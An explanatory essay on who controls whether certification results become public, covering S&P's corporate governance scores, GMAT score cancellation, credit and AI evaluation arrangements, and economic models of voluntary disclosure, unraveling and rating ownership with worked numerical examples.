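# Who Owns a Rating: How Certified Parties Can Withhold Bad Results, from Credit Ratings to AI Evaluations

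## What it means to own a rating

Certification means testing or grading something so that other people can rely on the result. The *certifier*, which does the testing, may be a credit rating agency, an examination board, a security laboratory or a group that evaluates AI models. The *certified party* is the firm or person being tested, who usually pays for the work or grants the access it requires. In many of these markets, the certified party sees the grade first and then decides whether anyone else will see it. Economists have analysed this right to decide as a form of ownership.

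In the early 2000s, the American rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) sold corporate governance scores alongside its credit ratings, and the company that hired S&P for an evaluation decided whether S&P made the score public. The scores graded, on a scale from 1 to 10, how well a company's board, disclosures and voting rules served its shareholders. S&P stated the publication terms in *Fannie Mae, First US Company to Receive S&P Corporate Governance Score* (2003), its 31 January announcement of a 9.0 for the American housing finance company. Andrea Esposito, who ran the governance practice in North America, also told IR Impact in *Ratings game* (2003) that publication was "up to the company".

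The economists Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada (2007) report in *The Ownership of Ratings* that, according to S&P, a "majority" of companies did not reveal their scores. S&P also promised not to disclose whether a given company had approached it. The economists give no count for "majority", but they thank two people at S&P's governance unit for conversations, so the word probably came from someone who knew. An investor who looked at a company without a public score in 2003 could not tell whether it had never asked for one or had asked and disliked the result.

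Even Fannie Mae's place in the sequence is a little unclear. The press release called it the first US company to receive a score. A research note with the previous day's date, Standard & Poor's' *Fannie Mae Assigned Standard&Poor's First Public U.S. Corporate Governance Score* (2003), has "first publicly disclosed score" instead, which leaves room for US companies that got a score earlier and said nothing. (S&P had sold the product in the US only since late 2002, so there cannot have been many.)

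In September 2005 S&P stopped providing public governance scores for US companies and withdrew Fannie Mae's, according to Investment Executive's *Standard & Poor's won't make public corporate goverance scores for U.S. companies* (2005). S&P had just cut Fannie Mae's score from 7 to 6, the magazine CFO reported, because the company was late with its disclosures while it restated its accounts. The cut became public, which suggests that a company could not easily reverse its decision to have its score published.

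Business school applicants who take the GMAT, an admissions exam run by the Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC), work under similar terms. According to GMAC's *Sending Your Score to Up to Five Programs (for Free)*, candidates see their official score before deciding whether to send it, and each report covers only one sitting. If a candidate has not shared a report, GMAC will not tell a school anything about that person's test appointment, though it will confirm whether a report is forged, according to *Fairness First* (2025).

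### Ownership, and what an owner cannot do

The meaning of "ownership" here comes from the economist Oliver Hart. No contract can list every use of an asset in advance, so somebody must have the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Hart calls this right *residual control* and defines ownership as having it. He writes in his 1995 book, in a passage quoted by Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, that the owner may decide every usage "not inconsistent with a prior contract, custom or law". For a machine, this means deciding who runs it and when. A rating has few uses apart from being shown to people, so *rating ownership* is the right to decide whether outsiders see a finished grade.

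Hart's qualification about prior contracts matters in practice. A GMAT candidate owns the score only within terms that GMAC wrote. GMAC may revoke a score at any time if it has a good-faith reason to doubt it, and it then notifies the schools that received it. A cancellation for a policy violation stays on the candidate's report regardless of the candidate's wishes. S&P has given different clients different rights. In *Financial Institutions Criteria*, an older criteria book for banks and finance companies, S&P "reserves the right to disseminate the rating", which is nearly the opposite of what it offered buyers of governance scores.

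An owner of a rating also cannot change it. Economists use the term *hard information* for a result that its holder can show or hide but not alter. A GMAT score is hard because GMAC will expose a forged report. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues assume that ratings are hard, and they defend the assumption as a simple way to represent certifiers who choose not to manipulate their findings because their reputations are valuable.

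That assumption separates two complaints about certifiers that people often confuse: *suppression*, which is withholding an honest grade, and *inflation*, which is issuing a better grade than the certifier's own evidence supports. Inflation requires a certifier who is corrupt, or at least pliable. Suppression can happen even when the certifier does careful work and reports it faithfully to the client. Every grade that reaches the public can be accurate, and the public can still get a flattering picture of the market. Making certifiers more independent or their methods more rigorous helps prevent inflation but does very little to prevent suppression.

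Fannie Mae's 9.0 from S&P shows how hard it can be to know whether to complain of inflation or suppression. Weeks before S&P announced the score, another rater, GovernanceMetrics International, had given the company an unimpressive governance grade, as Inside Mortgage Finance reported in *New Rating Agency Gives Fannie, Freddie Low Grades for Their Corporate Governance* (2002). By 2005 Fannie Mae had gone more than a year without reporting financial results. This is thin evidence that S&P inflated the score. GovernanceMetrics graded companies from public documents while S&P held long discussions with executives and directors, so the two could honestly disagree, and S&P could also have made an honest mistake. A complaint of suppression would concern the companies whose scores nobody saw, and it would be fair even if the 9.0 was exactly right.

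Reducing one of the two problems may also worsen the other. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues conjecture in a footnote that where a certifier *can* falsify its grades, a client with the right to hide a bad grade has less reason to bribe the certifier for a better one. They don't prove this, but if it is true, a rule that required every grade to be disclosed would put more pressure on certifiers to falsify them.

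### Four decisions

Owning a rating involves at least four decisions, and different parties can control them.

Someone has to decide whether to test at all, and for S&P's governance scores that was the company. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote their shares, ran a competing product that covered about 7,500 companies "whether they want to be rated or not", as its spokeswoman told IR Impact. Those companies could not withhold a bad result, because they had no choice about being rated. But ratings made without a company's cooperation were less thorough. GovernanceMetrics would ask for internal documents such as codes of conduct only when a company invited it in, and the agencies assured clients that they would not release confidential material such as board minutes without permission. Much of the certified party's power over publication comes from its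 ability to set conditions on the cooperation that the most informative tests need.

A separate decision is whether outsiders learn that a test took place. The GMAT has handled this both ways. Under the older rules, which the Rotman School of Management in Toronto explained to its applicants, a candidate could cancel a score, but the school would see a "C" in its place and know that the candidate had taken the test. GMAC announced the end of the "C" in July 2015, according to Poets&Quants' *Score Cancellations Now Allowed On GMAT* (2015), and applied the change retroactively to earlier cancellations. After that, GMAC could tell candidates who cancelled that "only you will know". S&P's promise not to disclose who had approached it gave companies the same secrecy. Such an arrangement is called *secret hiring*, because outsiders cannot tell whether anyone engaged a certifier. In the formal model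 of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, no rating stays hidden without it.

An owner with several results can choose which to show, as a GMAT candidate does by sending the report of the best sitting. Credit ratings allow a similar choice over time. S&P Global Ratings sells public ratings, private ratings that go to a restricted list of up to 145 users, and confidential ratings that it does not distribute. The agency applies the same analysis to all three, and a client can later convert a confidential rating into a private or public one. A company can therefore learn its grade, wait, and make it public only if it is pleased.

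The last decision is who approves the wording. This hardly matters for a GMAT score, which is a few numbers on a standard form, but it matters more when the certifier writes prose. Under its *Policy on Distributing Credit Ratings, Reports and Updates* (2023), the rating agency Capital Intelligence sends the rated entity an advance copy of its announcement at least a full working day before publication. Seeing a text early is not the same as approving it. Some contracts go further and include *publication review*, a term under which the certified party must see or approve the evaluator's text before release. A party that can veto wording can have a damaging paragraph removed and still publish "the report", which is suppression on a small scale. If it can also have the remaining paragraphs softened, the information is no longer hard, and hiding a finding becomes difficult to distinguish from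 falsifying it.

The table compares four kinds of test on these decisions. Its last two rows describe common arrangements loosely, because private contracts set the terms, which vary a good deal.

| | Whether to test | Whether outsiders learn of the test | Which result outsiders see | Who controls the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating (at the issuer's request) | Issuer | Issuer, by choosing a public, private or confidential rating | Issuer, if it starts with a confidential rating; otherwise largely the agency | Agency; the issuer may get an advance copy |
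| Exam score (GMAT) | Candidate | Candidate, except after a policy violation or technical fault | Candidate, one sitting per report | GMAC, on a fixed form |
| Penetration test (hired testers attack a firm's own systems to find weaknesses) | The firm, sometimes because a customer or regulator insists | Usually the firm | Usually the firm, which may share only a summary | Testers write; the firm often comments on a draft |
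| AI evaluation by an outside group | Developer before release, since it controls access; anyone with access afterwards | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Evaluator, sometimes subject to publication review |

The columns show that the certified party has the most control over whether a test happens and the least over the text. AI evaluation before release is the least settled case, and what an evaluator may say depends on contract terms that outsiders rarely see.

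### Two kinds of harm

Whether suppression hurts anyone depends partly on how readers treat a missing grade. The *value of silence* is what readers in the market think a firm is worth when it shows no grade. They may be right or wrong, and suppression harms different people in each case.

Suppose that good governance adds between 0 and 100 to a company's value, with companies spread evenly over the range, so that the average is 50. Half of them buy a score in secret, and good and bad companies are equally likely to do so. Those that score below 41 hide it. The silent companies then include the half of the market that never asked for a score, worth 50 on average, and about another fifth of the market that asked and hid the result, worth about 20 on average. The average across both groups is about 41, so a company gains by hiding its score only if the score is below that.

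Investors who understand all this pay 41 for any company that discloses no score, and over many purchases they break even. But they have *lost information*, because they cannot tell a company worth 5 from one worth 95 and pay the same for both. The companies that never bought a score sell for about 9 less than they are worth on average, and the ones that hid a bad score sell for about 21 more, so the untested companies in effect subsidize the ones that hid their scores.

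Now suppose that investors treat silence as no news and pay 50 for a silent company, a case of *biased belief*. Every company with a score below 50 gains by hiding it, so the share of all companies hiding a score grows from about a fifth to a quarter. Silent companies are worth just under 42 on average, and investors overpay by an average of about 8 for each one. The untested companies get a fair price on average, and the buyers bear the whole loss.

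The first harm is easy to underrate because people's beliefs are still correct on average. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues acknowledge that information has no social value in their model, where investors are indifferent to risk, and they assume that more disclosure is better. Outside the model, information matters whenever it would have changed what someone did, such as a shareholder who would have voted against the board or a customer who would have kept its data away from a firm that had failed a security test.

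Biased belief and lost information also need different remedies. Publishing a count of hidden grades can correct biased belief without revealing any of the grades, and S&P's admission that a "majority" of scores stayed private was a rough count of this kind. Its credit business still makes similar disclosures. In a note in *This Week In Credit* (2025), S&P Global Ratings warns that its tallies of upgrades and downgrades exclude confidential ratings, although its default tally includes confidential issuers. A careful reader can allow for this gap, but only releasing the individual ratings would restore the lost information.

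Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take a missing grade as worse news than it is. In *Enhancements to the GMAT™ Test Taking and Test Preparation Experiences*, GMAC gave this as a reason for dropping the "C", saying that the change prevents misinterpretation and "unfair weighting" of cancelled scores. Not all schools may have been so harsh. The Rotman School of Management told applicants that it saw a run of earlier scores as a sign of determination, and that the problem with a "C" was that it hid how much they had improved.

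## When silence gives a bad result away

Someone who sees no grade has to guess why. Two economists showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, the right guess is always that the grade is the worst possible, so a firm gains nothing by hiding it. Economists call the argument *unraveling* because the best firms disclose their grades first and the others then follow.

In a simple example, five firms are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to a buyer. An honest certifier has graded all of them, and each firm can show its grade or keep quiet. Buyers know all this but cannot tell the firms apart. If every firm keeps quiet, buyers pay the average, 3, for any of them. Firms 4 and 5 can get more by showing their grades, so they do. Buyers now pay only 2 for a silent firm, the average of 1, 2 and 3, so firm 3 shows its grade too. That lowers the average to 1.5, and firm 2 does the same. Only firm 1 is still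 silent, and it sells for 1, the same price it would get by showing its grade.

The rounds describe how a buyer reasons, and a market doesn't have to go through them one at a time. The argument also holds for more than five firms. Smith, at Stanford University, proves it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* for grades spread continuously over a range. If firms hide grades below some cutoff, the average hidden grade is lower than the cutoff. A firm just under the cutoff is therefore worth more than buyers will pay for a firm that stays silent, so it would rather disclose. This rules out every cutoff except the bottom of the range.

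Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reaches the same conclusion in one step. A seller has boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples, knows how many are in each, and may not lie. If the seller says a box holds "at least six apples", it must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed at least seven. If the seller says nothing, the box is empty. Vague but true statements therefore don't help the seller, since buyers assume the lowest number that fits the statement. Grossman chose a setting that favours concealment, with a single seller who will never meet these buyers again and has no reputation to protect. The buyers need no experience of the seller, because they can work out what silence means by considering which sellers would choose it.

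*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything that matters to the purchase.

If this were the whole story, rating ownership would be worth nothing. A law against forging grades would be enough to get all of them published, and a law that required publication would add nothing. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues point out that the research on voluntary disclosure generally gives the owner of a rating no reason to conceal it. But most of S&P's governance clients did conceal theirs, so at least one of the conditions must have failed. The conditions are these:

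- Buyers know that every firm holds a result.
- Showing the result costs the firm nothing.
- Buyers can verify what the firm shows them.
- Buyers are sceptical, and pay for a silent firm only what silent firms are really worth.

Verification matters because anyone can make a claim that nobody can check. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Where quality is too hard to verify, he argues, a seller can offer a warranty on something buyers can observe later, such as a breakdown. Buyers will then draw the same harsh conclusion about a seller who offers less than full cover. A certifier's grade is meant to make verification easy, so the other conditions are more likely to fail.

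### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the argument, such as the expense of having a result verified or the damage from what competitors learn. With this cost, a firm discloses only if its quality exceeds the value the market assigns to a silent firm by at least that amount.

Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that disclosure costs c. Smith's condition for the threshold T is that T − c equals the average quality of the firms below T. That average is T/2, so T = 2c. If the cost is 0.1, firms below 0.2 keep quiet and buyers pay 0.1 for each of them. A firm worth 0.15 still keeps quiet, even though it sells for only 0.1, because disclosing would leave it with 0.05. If the cost is 0.4, every firm below 0.8 keeps quiet, including many that are better than average. If the cost is 0.5 or more,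 no firm discloses.

In this model, disclosure is a waste for firms as a group. The average price across the market is 0.5 whether or not anyone discloses, but when disclosure costs 0.1, four firms in five pay for it, which leaves the average firm with 0.42. As Smith notes, a firm would do better if it could commit in advance never to disclose. The quality of the test matters too. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) recounts Verrecchia's later finding that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts the firm more.

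Costs don't explain very well why a company would withhold its S&P governance score. S&P published a score at no extra charge, according to Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, and competitors learn little from a number from 1 to 10. The cost explanation fits better when outsiders are sure that the information exists. One of Smith's examples is companies that black out parts of the contracts they must file with the American securities regulator. Readers can see that something has been blacked out, and the companies hide it anyway.

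### When nobody knows whether there is a result

Milgrom saw the weakness in assuming that every seller is known to have a result. He wrote that the buyer in his model can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested making the number of facts the seller holds random and impossible to verify, but did not develop the idea.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, whose release would move the share price but not the earnings themselves. The disclosure costs Verrecchia described could not explain this. Dye's answer was that investors are unsure whether the manager has any information. A manager with none cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with none. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the model further in *Disclosure when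 the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

Secret hiring creates this situation. To work out how much a firm can hide, suppose again that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A firm holds a result with probability p, regardless of its quality, and the result shows that quality exactly. Let t be the value of silence. A firm that holds a result discloses it if it is above t and hides it if it is below.

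The silent firms include all those without a result, a share 1 − p of the market, whose average quality is 1/2. They also include those that hold a result below t, a share pt of the market, whose average quality is t/2. Sceptical buyers pay the average over both groups:

t = [(1 − p)(1/2) + pt(t/2)] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² = (1 − p)(1 − 2t). Adding (1 − p)t² to both sides turns this into

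t² = (1 − p)(1 − t)²

Now write s for the square root of 1 − p. Taking square roots gives t = s(1 − t), and therefore

t = s/(1 + s)

When half of the firms hold a result, s is about 0.71 and t is about 0.41. The rounds of reasoning still happen, but they soon end. If silence were worth 0.5, every tested firm above 0.5 would disclose, and the value of silence would drop to 0.417. Tested firms between 0.417 and 0.5 would then disclose too, which would lower it to about 0.414, where it settles. It falls no further because the firms without a result, which are worth 0.5 on average, have nothing to disclose and stay silent however little silence is worth.

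The table gives the results for three values of p. The first row covers the governance scores worth between 0 and 100, where silence was valued at 41.

| Chance that a firm holds a result (p) | Threshold, and value of silence (t) | Share of all firms that are silent | Mean published grade | Average loss of a firm with no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 0.62 | 0.26 |
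| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 0.55 | 0.41 |

Even slight doubt about whether a firm has a result lets many firms hide bad ones. When p is 0.99, only one firm in a hundred has no result, yet one in ten is silent, so nine firms are hiding a result for every one that has none. The threshold falls slowly as doubt shrinks because it depends on the square root of the doubt. To get it down to 0.01, p would have to reach about 0.9999.

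The published grades are spread evenly between t and 1, so their mean is (1 + t)/2. That is always above the true mean of 0.5, and the gap is widest when tests are rare.

How often firms disclose reveals little about how good they are. Smith shows that if quality follows a normal distribution, the chance that a firm discloses depends only on the chance that it holds a result, not on the mean or spread of quality. If everyone knows that an industry is unusually good, buyers also expect more of its silent firms, so the threshold for disclosing rises too.

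Outside news can expose a firm that has been hiding a bad result. Jung and Kwon suggest that if investors independently learn bad news, and managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared, investors can conclude that the managers had that information all along. In the example with p at 0.5, suppose investors learn that no firm in the market is worth more than 0.6. The threshold falls in proportion, from 0.41 to about 0.25. A firm that had been hiding a result of 0.3 now publishes it, and unless the firm had time for a new test, investors can tell that it chose to withhold the result earlier.

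### Where the model misses

S&P reported that a majority of its clients hid their scores, which is more than the model predicts. In the model, when quality is spread evenly, the share of firms that hide a result they hold is t, which is always below one half. Quality may have been spread unevenly, with a few excellent companies pulling the average up so that most companies fell below it. Publishing may have had drawbacks that are hard to see from outside. Real firms also choose whether to get tested, while in the model this is random, so the companies that bought scores may have been worse than average, or may have wanted a private diagnosis and never meant to publish. S&P's report, the only fact available about its scores, isn't detailed enough to show which explanation is right.

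Elsewhere, firms hide less than the theory predicts. Managers often volunteer bad news about earnings, and Smith cites a 2020 estimate by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that models of voluntary disclosure cannot explain how often they do so. The models assume that a manager cares only about today's price. Real managers may also want a reputation for candour, or fear that shareholders will sue them for withholding bad news. Smith also doubts that Dye's model suits earnings forecasts, because it is hard to see how a company could have no useful information about its own earnings. He thinks it suits drug companies better, since outsiders don't know when the results of a clinical trial will arrive.

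Even a firm known to have been tested could benefit from staying silent, as long as buyers think it might have a reason other than a bad result. Smith mentions that the model works equally well if some managers have information but do not care about the share price, or have no credible way to convey it. Their innocent silence gives the same cover to managers with bad news.

### Who gains and who loses

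Sceptical buyers are right on average, because their mistakes about individual silent firms cancel out. When p is 0.5, for example, 29% of firms sell for an average of 0.71, and the 71% that stay silent sell for 0.41. The average price across all firms is 0.5, which is also their true average quality.

Firms with published grades neither gain nor lose. Firms that never had a result subsidize the ones that hide theirs, and each untested firm loses more as testing spreads. When 99% of the market has a result, an untested firm loses 0.41 on average, which is most of what it is worth. There are few untested firms by then, and the total that passes from them to the firms with hidden results is much smaller, but each one has a strong reason to get tested.

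The cutoff that tested firms choose to suit themselves is also the worst one possible for untested firms. Smith cites a 2011 result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that the value of silence is lower in equilibrium than under any other disclosure rule. With p at 0.5, silence would be worth 0.43 if tested firms hid only results below 0.2, and 0.44 if they hid everything below 0.7. Hiding fewer bad results would raise the average among silent firms, and so would hiding some good ones.

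An untested firm would gladly prove that it has no result. If outsiders could see who had hired a certifier, buyers could tell untested firms from those withholding a result. They would pay 0.5 for a firm that had never hired one, and the firms that had would reveal their results one after another, down to the worst, as the original five did. The old "C" on a GMAT report let outsiders make this distinction, while a promise of secrecy like S&P's prevents it.

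### Readers who think nothing of it

All of this assumes sceptical buyers who know that the firm might hold a result, see why it would want to hide a bad one, and lower their offer accordingly, which is a lot to expect of them. Milgrom's model also has an equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone) where the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports and the salesman reports nothing useful. He sets it aside because it seems unreasonable for a buyer to ignore precise information. Finding out how people actually interpret silence takes experiments.

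Suppose buyers take silence to mean average quality. In the market of five, they keep paying 3 for a silent firm, so firms 1 and 2 never publish their grades, although everyone knows they have them. In the continuous case, the threshold is 0.5 and the mean published grade is 0.75, whatever the value of p. A few sceptical buyers don't protect the rest, because the trusting buyers outbid them for the silent firms.

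With such buyers, wider testing increases overpayment. When half of the firms hold a result, buyers overpay by 0.08 for each silent firm, as in the governance example. When 90% hold one, few untested firms remain to raise the average among silent firms, and buyers overpay by 0.20. At 99%, they overpay by about 0.25, and half of all firms are hiding a result, compared with the 9% that could hide one if buyers were sceptical.

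## Why a certifier would let its client hide a grade

The disclosure models so far assume that a firm already has the right to hide its result. S&P wrote that right into its contracts for governance scores, although it could have insisted on publishing every score or charged companies extra for publication. In Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' model, a certifier gives clients this right because it would otherwise lose them to a competitor. A client values the right only if it is unsure of its own quality and can hire the certifier in secret.

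### The model

A firm is worth v to investors, where v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The firm doesn't know v, but it has a private signal that may be too high or too low by up to θ. If θ is 0.4 and the signal is 0.5, the firm knows only that it is worth between 0.1 and 0.9. A certifier can learn v exactly at a cost of c. Investors value every firm at 0.5 before they learn anything.

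Certifiers first announce their fees, their rule for publishing grades, and whether they keep their clients' names secret. Each firm looks at its signal and decides whether to buy a rating. Once the certifier and the client know the grade, they may agree to replace their contract. The certifier then publishes or withholds the grade as the contract in force requires, and investors pay what they now expect the firm to be worth.

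The chance to renegotiate largely determines what gets published. Suppose the client's price is 0.3 when no grade is published, and the contract requires publication. A client with a grade of 0.1 would lose 0.2 from publication, so it would pay up to 0.2 to prevent it, and the certifier loses nothing by agreeing. A contract to hide a grade of 0.8 would be renegotiated too, because publishing the grade would raise the client's price by 0.5. Whatever the two sign at the start, they end up publishing grades above 0.3 and hiding those below it. Investors would like to see the low grades too, but they take no part in the negotiation.

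Credit rating agencies have had a similar practice. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) cites a 2008 report by the American securities regulator on issuers who disliked a proposed rating and lost their appeal against it. The issuer could pay the agency a "break-up fee" for its work, and the rating might never be published.

### When the right to hide is worthless

If outsiders can see who has hired a certifier, unraveling leads every client to disclose its grade. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues show that this holds for any fees and any number of certifiers. It also holds when hiring is secret if every firm buys a rating, because investors then know that a silent firm is withholding one.

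The right to hide a grade is also worthless to a firm that knows its own quality. If such a firm foresees a grade it would want to hide, it can save the fee by not applying.

This remains true even if the test makes mistakes and can give a good firm a bad grade. Suppose that only firms worth at least 0.4 apply, and that the test can be wrong by up to 0.2 in either direction. A firm worth 0.45 gets a grade of 0.3. Investors who see the grade know that the firm is worth at most 0.5, and at least 0.4 because it applied, so they pay about 0.45. If the firm hid the grade, investors would assume it had never applied and pay less than 0.4. The firm is better off publishing, because even a bad grade shows that it applied.

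So in the model, grades can be hidden only if firms are unsure of their own quality and some of them stay away from the certifier. Whether any stay away depends on the price, which in turn depends on competition.

### A single certifier rates everyone

A monopolist in this model can charge each client everything the client gains from the rating. Its profit per firm in the market then comes to

profit = 1/2 − t − (share of firms rated) × c

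where t is the value of silence. The monopolist earns more when silence is worth less, and it can lower the value of silence by rating more firms.

If a test costs the certifier c = 0.2, it loses money on a firm whose signal puts its worth between 0 and 0.1, because it can collect only 0.05 from such a firm on average. The certifier still accepts the firm, because each weak firm it rates leaves fewer innocent explanations for having no published grade, and every better firm becomes willing to pay more. The certifier ends up rating every firm and publishing every grade. A firm with no published grade is then valued at zero, and the certifier's profit is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per firm.

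Faure-Grimaud and colleagues show that under a monopolist certifier's best simple contract, the certifier charges nothing for the test and owns the rating. It then offers to publish the grade for a price equal to what publication adds to the firm's value. A firm whose grade isn't published is valued at nothing, so that price is the firm's entire value. The public gets full information, but the firm has no reason to improve because it keeps none of its value.

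This depends on quality being evenly spread. With other distributions, a monopolist may find it too expensive to rate the weakest firms, and the right to hide a grade could then be valuable even without competition.

### Competition brings in the right to hide

Two certifiers with the same costs undercut each other until every client expects to pay exactly c. Neither can afford to lose money on weak firms any longer, so firms with poor signals stay out of the market. These firms disclose nothing because they have no grade, and clients that hide bad grades can pass for them.

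If a certifier kept ownership of its ratings and charged for publication, it would collect more from clients with high grades, and its competitor could win those clients with a flat fee. When θ is greater than c, the only equilibrium with simple contracts is for both certifiers to charge c and give clients ownership of their ratings. S&P charged nothing extra for publication, so its terms were closer to this contract than to the monopolist's.

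Some clients hide their grades if and only if θ is greater than c. Suppose nobody hides a grade, and consider the firm whose signal m makes it indifferent between buying a rating and staying out. It expects a grade of m and pays c, so silence must be worth m − c. The worst grade it could get is m − θ. If θ is greater than c, that grade is worth less than silence, so the firm would hide it, which contradicts the assumption. If θ is smaller than c, even the worst grade is better than silence, so nobody wants to hide.

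For example, when c is 0.2 and θ is only 0.1, firms with signals above 0.41 buy ratings. The worst grade any of them can get is 0.31, and silence is worth 0.21, so none of them would hide a grade. More uncertainty makes the right to hide more useful because a client's grade can fall further below its signal. A silent client also gets a better price, because the firms that didn't buy ratings include more good ones with unlucky signals.

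Faure-Grimaud and colleagues point out that most of S&P's governance clients were outside the United States and Britain, in countries where governance was hardest to judge. That fits the prediction, although companies there may have bought scores simply because few other raters covered them.

### A worked example

Let θ be 0.4 and c be 0.2. Two conditions determine the cutoff signal m and the value of silence t.

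The firm at the cutoff must gain exactly c from a rating. Its true value is equally likely to be anywhere from m − θ to m + θ. The chance that its grade beats silence is (m + θ − t)/2θ, and if it does, the average gain is (m + θ − t)/2. Multiplying the two gives

(m + θ − t)²/4θ = c, so m + θ − t = 2√(θc) ≈ 0.566

Investors must also be right about silent firms on average, so the amounts by which some silent firms fall short of t must balance the amounts by which others exceed it. Every firm worth less than t is silent, which gives a total shortfall of t²/2. Firms worth more than t are silent only if their signals were below m, and their total excess is (m + θ − t)³/12θ. Setting the two equal gives

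t² = (m + θ − t)³/6θ ≈ 0.075

Silence is therefore worth about 0.27, and firms with signals above about 0.44, which make up 56% of all firms, buy ratings. They hide about 6% of the ratings they buy, so 3.4% of all firms have a hidden rating.

Published grades average 0.70, all ratings, including hidden ones, average 0.67, and all firms average 0.50. Hiding accounts for only about 0.03 of the 0.20 gap between the average investors see and the average for all firms, and the rest comes from which firms apply. Anyone correcting the published average for this bias would learn much more from the number of firms that never applied than from the number of hidden grades.

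Firms without a rating lose little here. They are worth 0.281 on average and sell for 0.275. In Dye's model, where chance decided which firms had a result, they lost 0.09 when half the market had a result. Here, unrated firms mostly have poor signals, so they lose less when buyers confuse them with firms that hid bad grades.

The table compares this outcome with that of a monopolist and with a rule under which competing certifiers must publish every grade they produce. The error in the last row is the average squared difference between what investors pay for a firm and what it is worth. Without ratings, it would be 0.083.

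| θ = 0.4, c = 0.2 | One certifier | Two certifiers, clients may hide | Two certifiers, all grades published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that buy a rating | 100% | 56% | 49% |
| Firms with a published grade | 100% | 53% | 49% |
| Lowest published grade | 0 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Mean published grade | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Value of silence | 0 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Investors' average squared error | 0 | 0.018 | 0.023 |

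Compulsory publication makes investors worse informed in this example. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues prove that the requirement can only raise the cutoff for applying, and they call its overall effect on information ambiguous. Here the cutoff rises from 0.44 to 0.51, because firms with middling signals no longer risk taking the test. Investors see the grades that firms used to hide, but they lose more information from the firms that stop applying. The published average barely moves, so it would be a poor measure of whether the rule had worked.

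The rule does save money. As in Verrecchia's model, firms as a group waste money by paying to disclose, so before seeing their signals they would prefer fewer ratings, or none. Each firm is drawn to the right to hide a rating, even though that right makes firms as a group worse off.

### Certifiers that reveal very little themselves

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, reached a very different conclusion about monopoly. In his model, sellers know their own quality, and the certifier chooses to reveal only whether they meet a minimal standard.

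In the simplest case, every seller meets the standard, and the certificate shows only that the seller bought one. With values between 0 and 1, the certifier charges 0.5. Buyers assume that a seller without a certificate is worthless, so every seller, even one worth 0.9, pays 0.5 for a certificate and then sells for 0.5. The certifier takes the entire value of the market.

As Faure-Grimaud and colleagues argue, renegotiation would undo this arrangement, because a seller worth 0.9 would offer the certifier up to 0.4 more to announce its true grade, and the certifier would accept. They also note that the monopolist's profit is the same in both models if tests cost nothing. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, trace Lizzeri's result to a different assumption, that the certifier charges one price for every certificate. If it could charge more for better ones, full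 disclosure would be among its most profitable choices. So theory does not firmly predict how much a monopolist will reveal, since the monopolist may earn the same by revealing everything or nothing.

The models also differ on the effect of competition. Lizzeri finds that it can lead to full disclosure, while in the ownership model it reduces the information that reaches investors. Before deciding whether to encourage more rating agencies, a regulator would need to know whether the agencies renegotiate with their clients and how much the clients know about themselves.

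A certifier can also keep some control over publication by charging for it separately. In *How to Sell Hard Information* (Ali, Haghpanah, Lin and colleagues, 2020), the certifier charges a low fee for the test and a second fee to disclose the result, and it makes the test noisy so that every client has some chance of a high score. Because the test is cheap, investors expect every client to have taken it and assume that an undisclosed score is low, which pushes clients to pay the second fee. A client might prefer to promise never to get tested, but investors wouldn't believe it.

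More recent work weakens the link between monopoly and full disclosure. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, assume that the seller can keep the good if the price is too low, and that a better good is worth more to the seller who keeps it. Purchases of certification are secret, and nobody knows the quality before the test. A monopolist certifier then chooses to leave some sellers untested, and some of the tested sellers hide their grades.

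Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a seller that keeps the good gets 60% of its quality. If every seller bought a grade, buyers would pay nothing for a good shown without one. A seller without a grade would keep the good and get 0.3 on average, so it would pay at most 0.2 for a grade that let it sell for 0.5 on average. If only 82% of sellers buy a grade, the formula from Dye's model implies that buyers pay 0.3 for a good shown without one. A grade is now worth 0.245 to a seller, because a seller with a bad grade can hide it and still get 0.3. Since 82% of 0.245 is 0.2, the certifier earns the same revenue with fewer tests. If tests cost anything at all, the certifier prefers to leave the other 18% of sellers untested, and 30% of the sellers that buy a grade hide it.

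The certifier in this example could tell the market more by measuring less precisely. If it gave every good below 0.6 the same failing grade, buyers would value a good with that grade at 0.3, every seller would buy a grade, and nobody would gain by hiding it. The average squared error of buyers' valuations would fall from 0.030 to 0.018. Asseyer and Weksler suggest this may be why non-profit bodies design coarse labels. Energy Star, the American government's label for efficient appliances, has three possible outcomes and covers 96% of the dishwasher market. Only about half of American municipal bonds carry a credit rating, which is given on a scale of around 20 steps. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because dishwashers and bonds differ in many other ways.

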